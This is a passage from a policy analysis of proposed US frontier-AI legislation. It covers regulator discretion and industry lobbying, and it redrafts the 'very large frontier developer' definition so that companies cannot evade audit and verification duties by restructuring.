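Khan also warns that an institution free to update its own standards can be influenced by the most technically capable party before it, which will usually be a developer. Exit applications, designations, advance rulings and the assignment of IVOs all rely on official judgment, so each gives developers another decision to lobby over. The House bill's requirement for public notice and comment applies to regulations, which do not include decisions about individual companies. Publishing each decision with reasons would let outsiders see whether the same companies repeatedly got favorable outcomes.

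Companies can exert influence earlier, when legislators write the thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast, Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the Illinois act. Because of their involvement, Rebecca Kern, a journalist it quotes, expects less industry resistance to federal legislation modeled on the state laws. Companies' advice is useful because they know better than anyone what an audit would involve, but they also know which definitions would be easy to escape.

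Broad wording closes gaps that precise wording leaves, but it gives the regulator more discretion. Khan mentions a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. It seems sensible to define money, dates and ownership precisely, and to reserve broad standards for arrangements designed to get around those definitions.

### One definition, rewritten

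The July bill's top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The following version combines several of the methods above:

> "Very large frontier developer" means a frontier developer that, in the 36 months before the first day of any calendar month, (A) incurred at least $10 billion in AI-related development expenditures; or (B) had more than $5 billion in gross revenues and incurred at least $1 billion in such expenditures. These totals include those of any entity that directly or indirectly controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it. Control is the power to direct an entity's management or policies through votes, contract, financing or any other means. Computing power that the developer uses counts at its market price, whoever pays for it. A person that acquires ownership of a frontier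 model, or of most of the assets used to develop one, is a frontier developer and takes on the seller's totals, except any part that it shows is unrelated to what it acquired. A developer that meets this definition keeps its status until the Under Secretary finds, on its application, that it meets neither test and has not moved the work elsewhere to achieve that. Every very large frontier developer is also a large frontier developer.

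The sentence on market prices is based on the AI Kill Switch Act, which values training at U.S. cloud prices. Without that sentence, a developer could stay under $10 billion by having a cloud company supply computing power at a nominal price in exchange for shares. The last sentence is needed because the July bill sets the compliance audit deadline by the date a company first becomes a "large" developer. A laboratory with no revenue would never become one, so it would never have a deadline.

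The table applies both versions to Larch and to a laboratory that spends as much as Larch but sells nothing.

| Move | July 2026 wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Make the research company a direct subsidiary of the sales company | Arguably neither auditor nor IVO | Both |
| Put research and sales under different owners | Auditor but no IVO | Both |
| Have no revenue | Neither | Both |
| Sell the business to a new, independent company on July 1, 2029 | Buyer needs an IVO by March 31, 2032 | Buyer needs an IVO by September 29, 2029 |
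| Buy a finished frontier model and only run it | Buyer may not be a developer | Buyer is a developer and takes on the seller's totals |
| Cut spending to just below $10 billion | IVO duty ends | IVO duty continues until the department agrees to end it |

The sale of the business still leaves a gap of up to 90 days, which only the successor clause in section 5(b) would close. The new wording would also expand the top tier beyond about five companies, because part (B) brings in large corporations with only moderate AI spending. If IVOs are scarce, Congress might prefer to start with part (A) alone.

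Birch and Cedar, the companies that split the training of one model, could still argue that neither had trained a frontier model, since that depends on a different definition. A laboratory that spent $9 billion and sold nothing would still have no auditor unless Congress also rewrote the lower tier. Any very large developer could still choose the IVO it expected to be most lenient.
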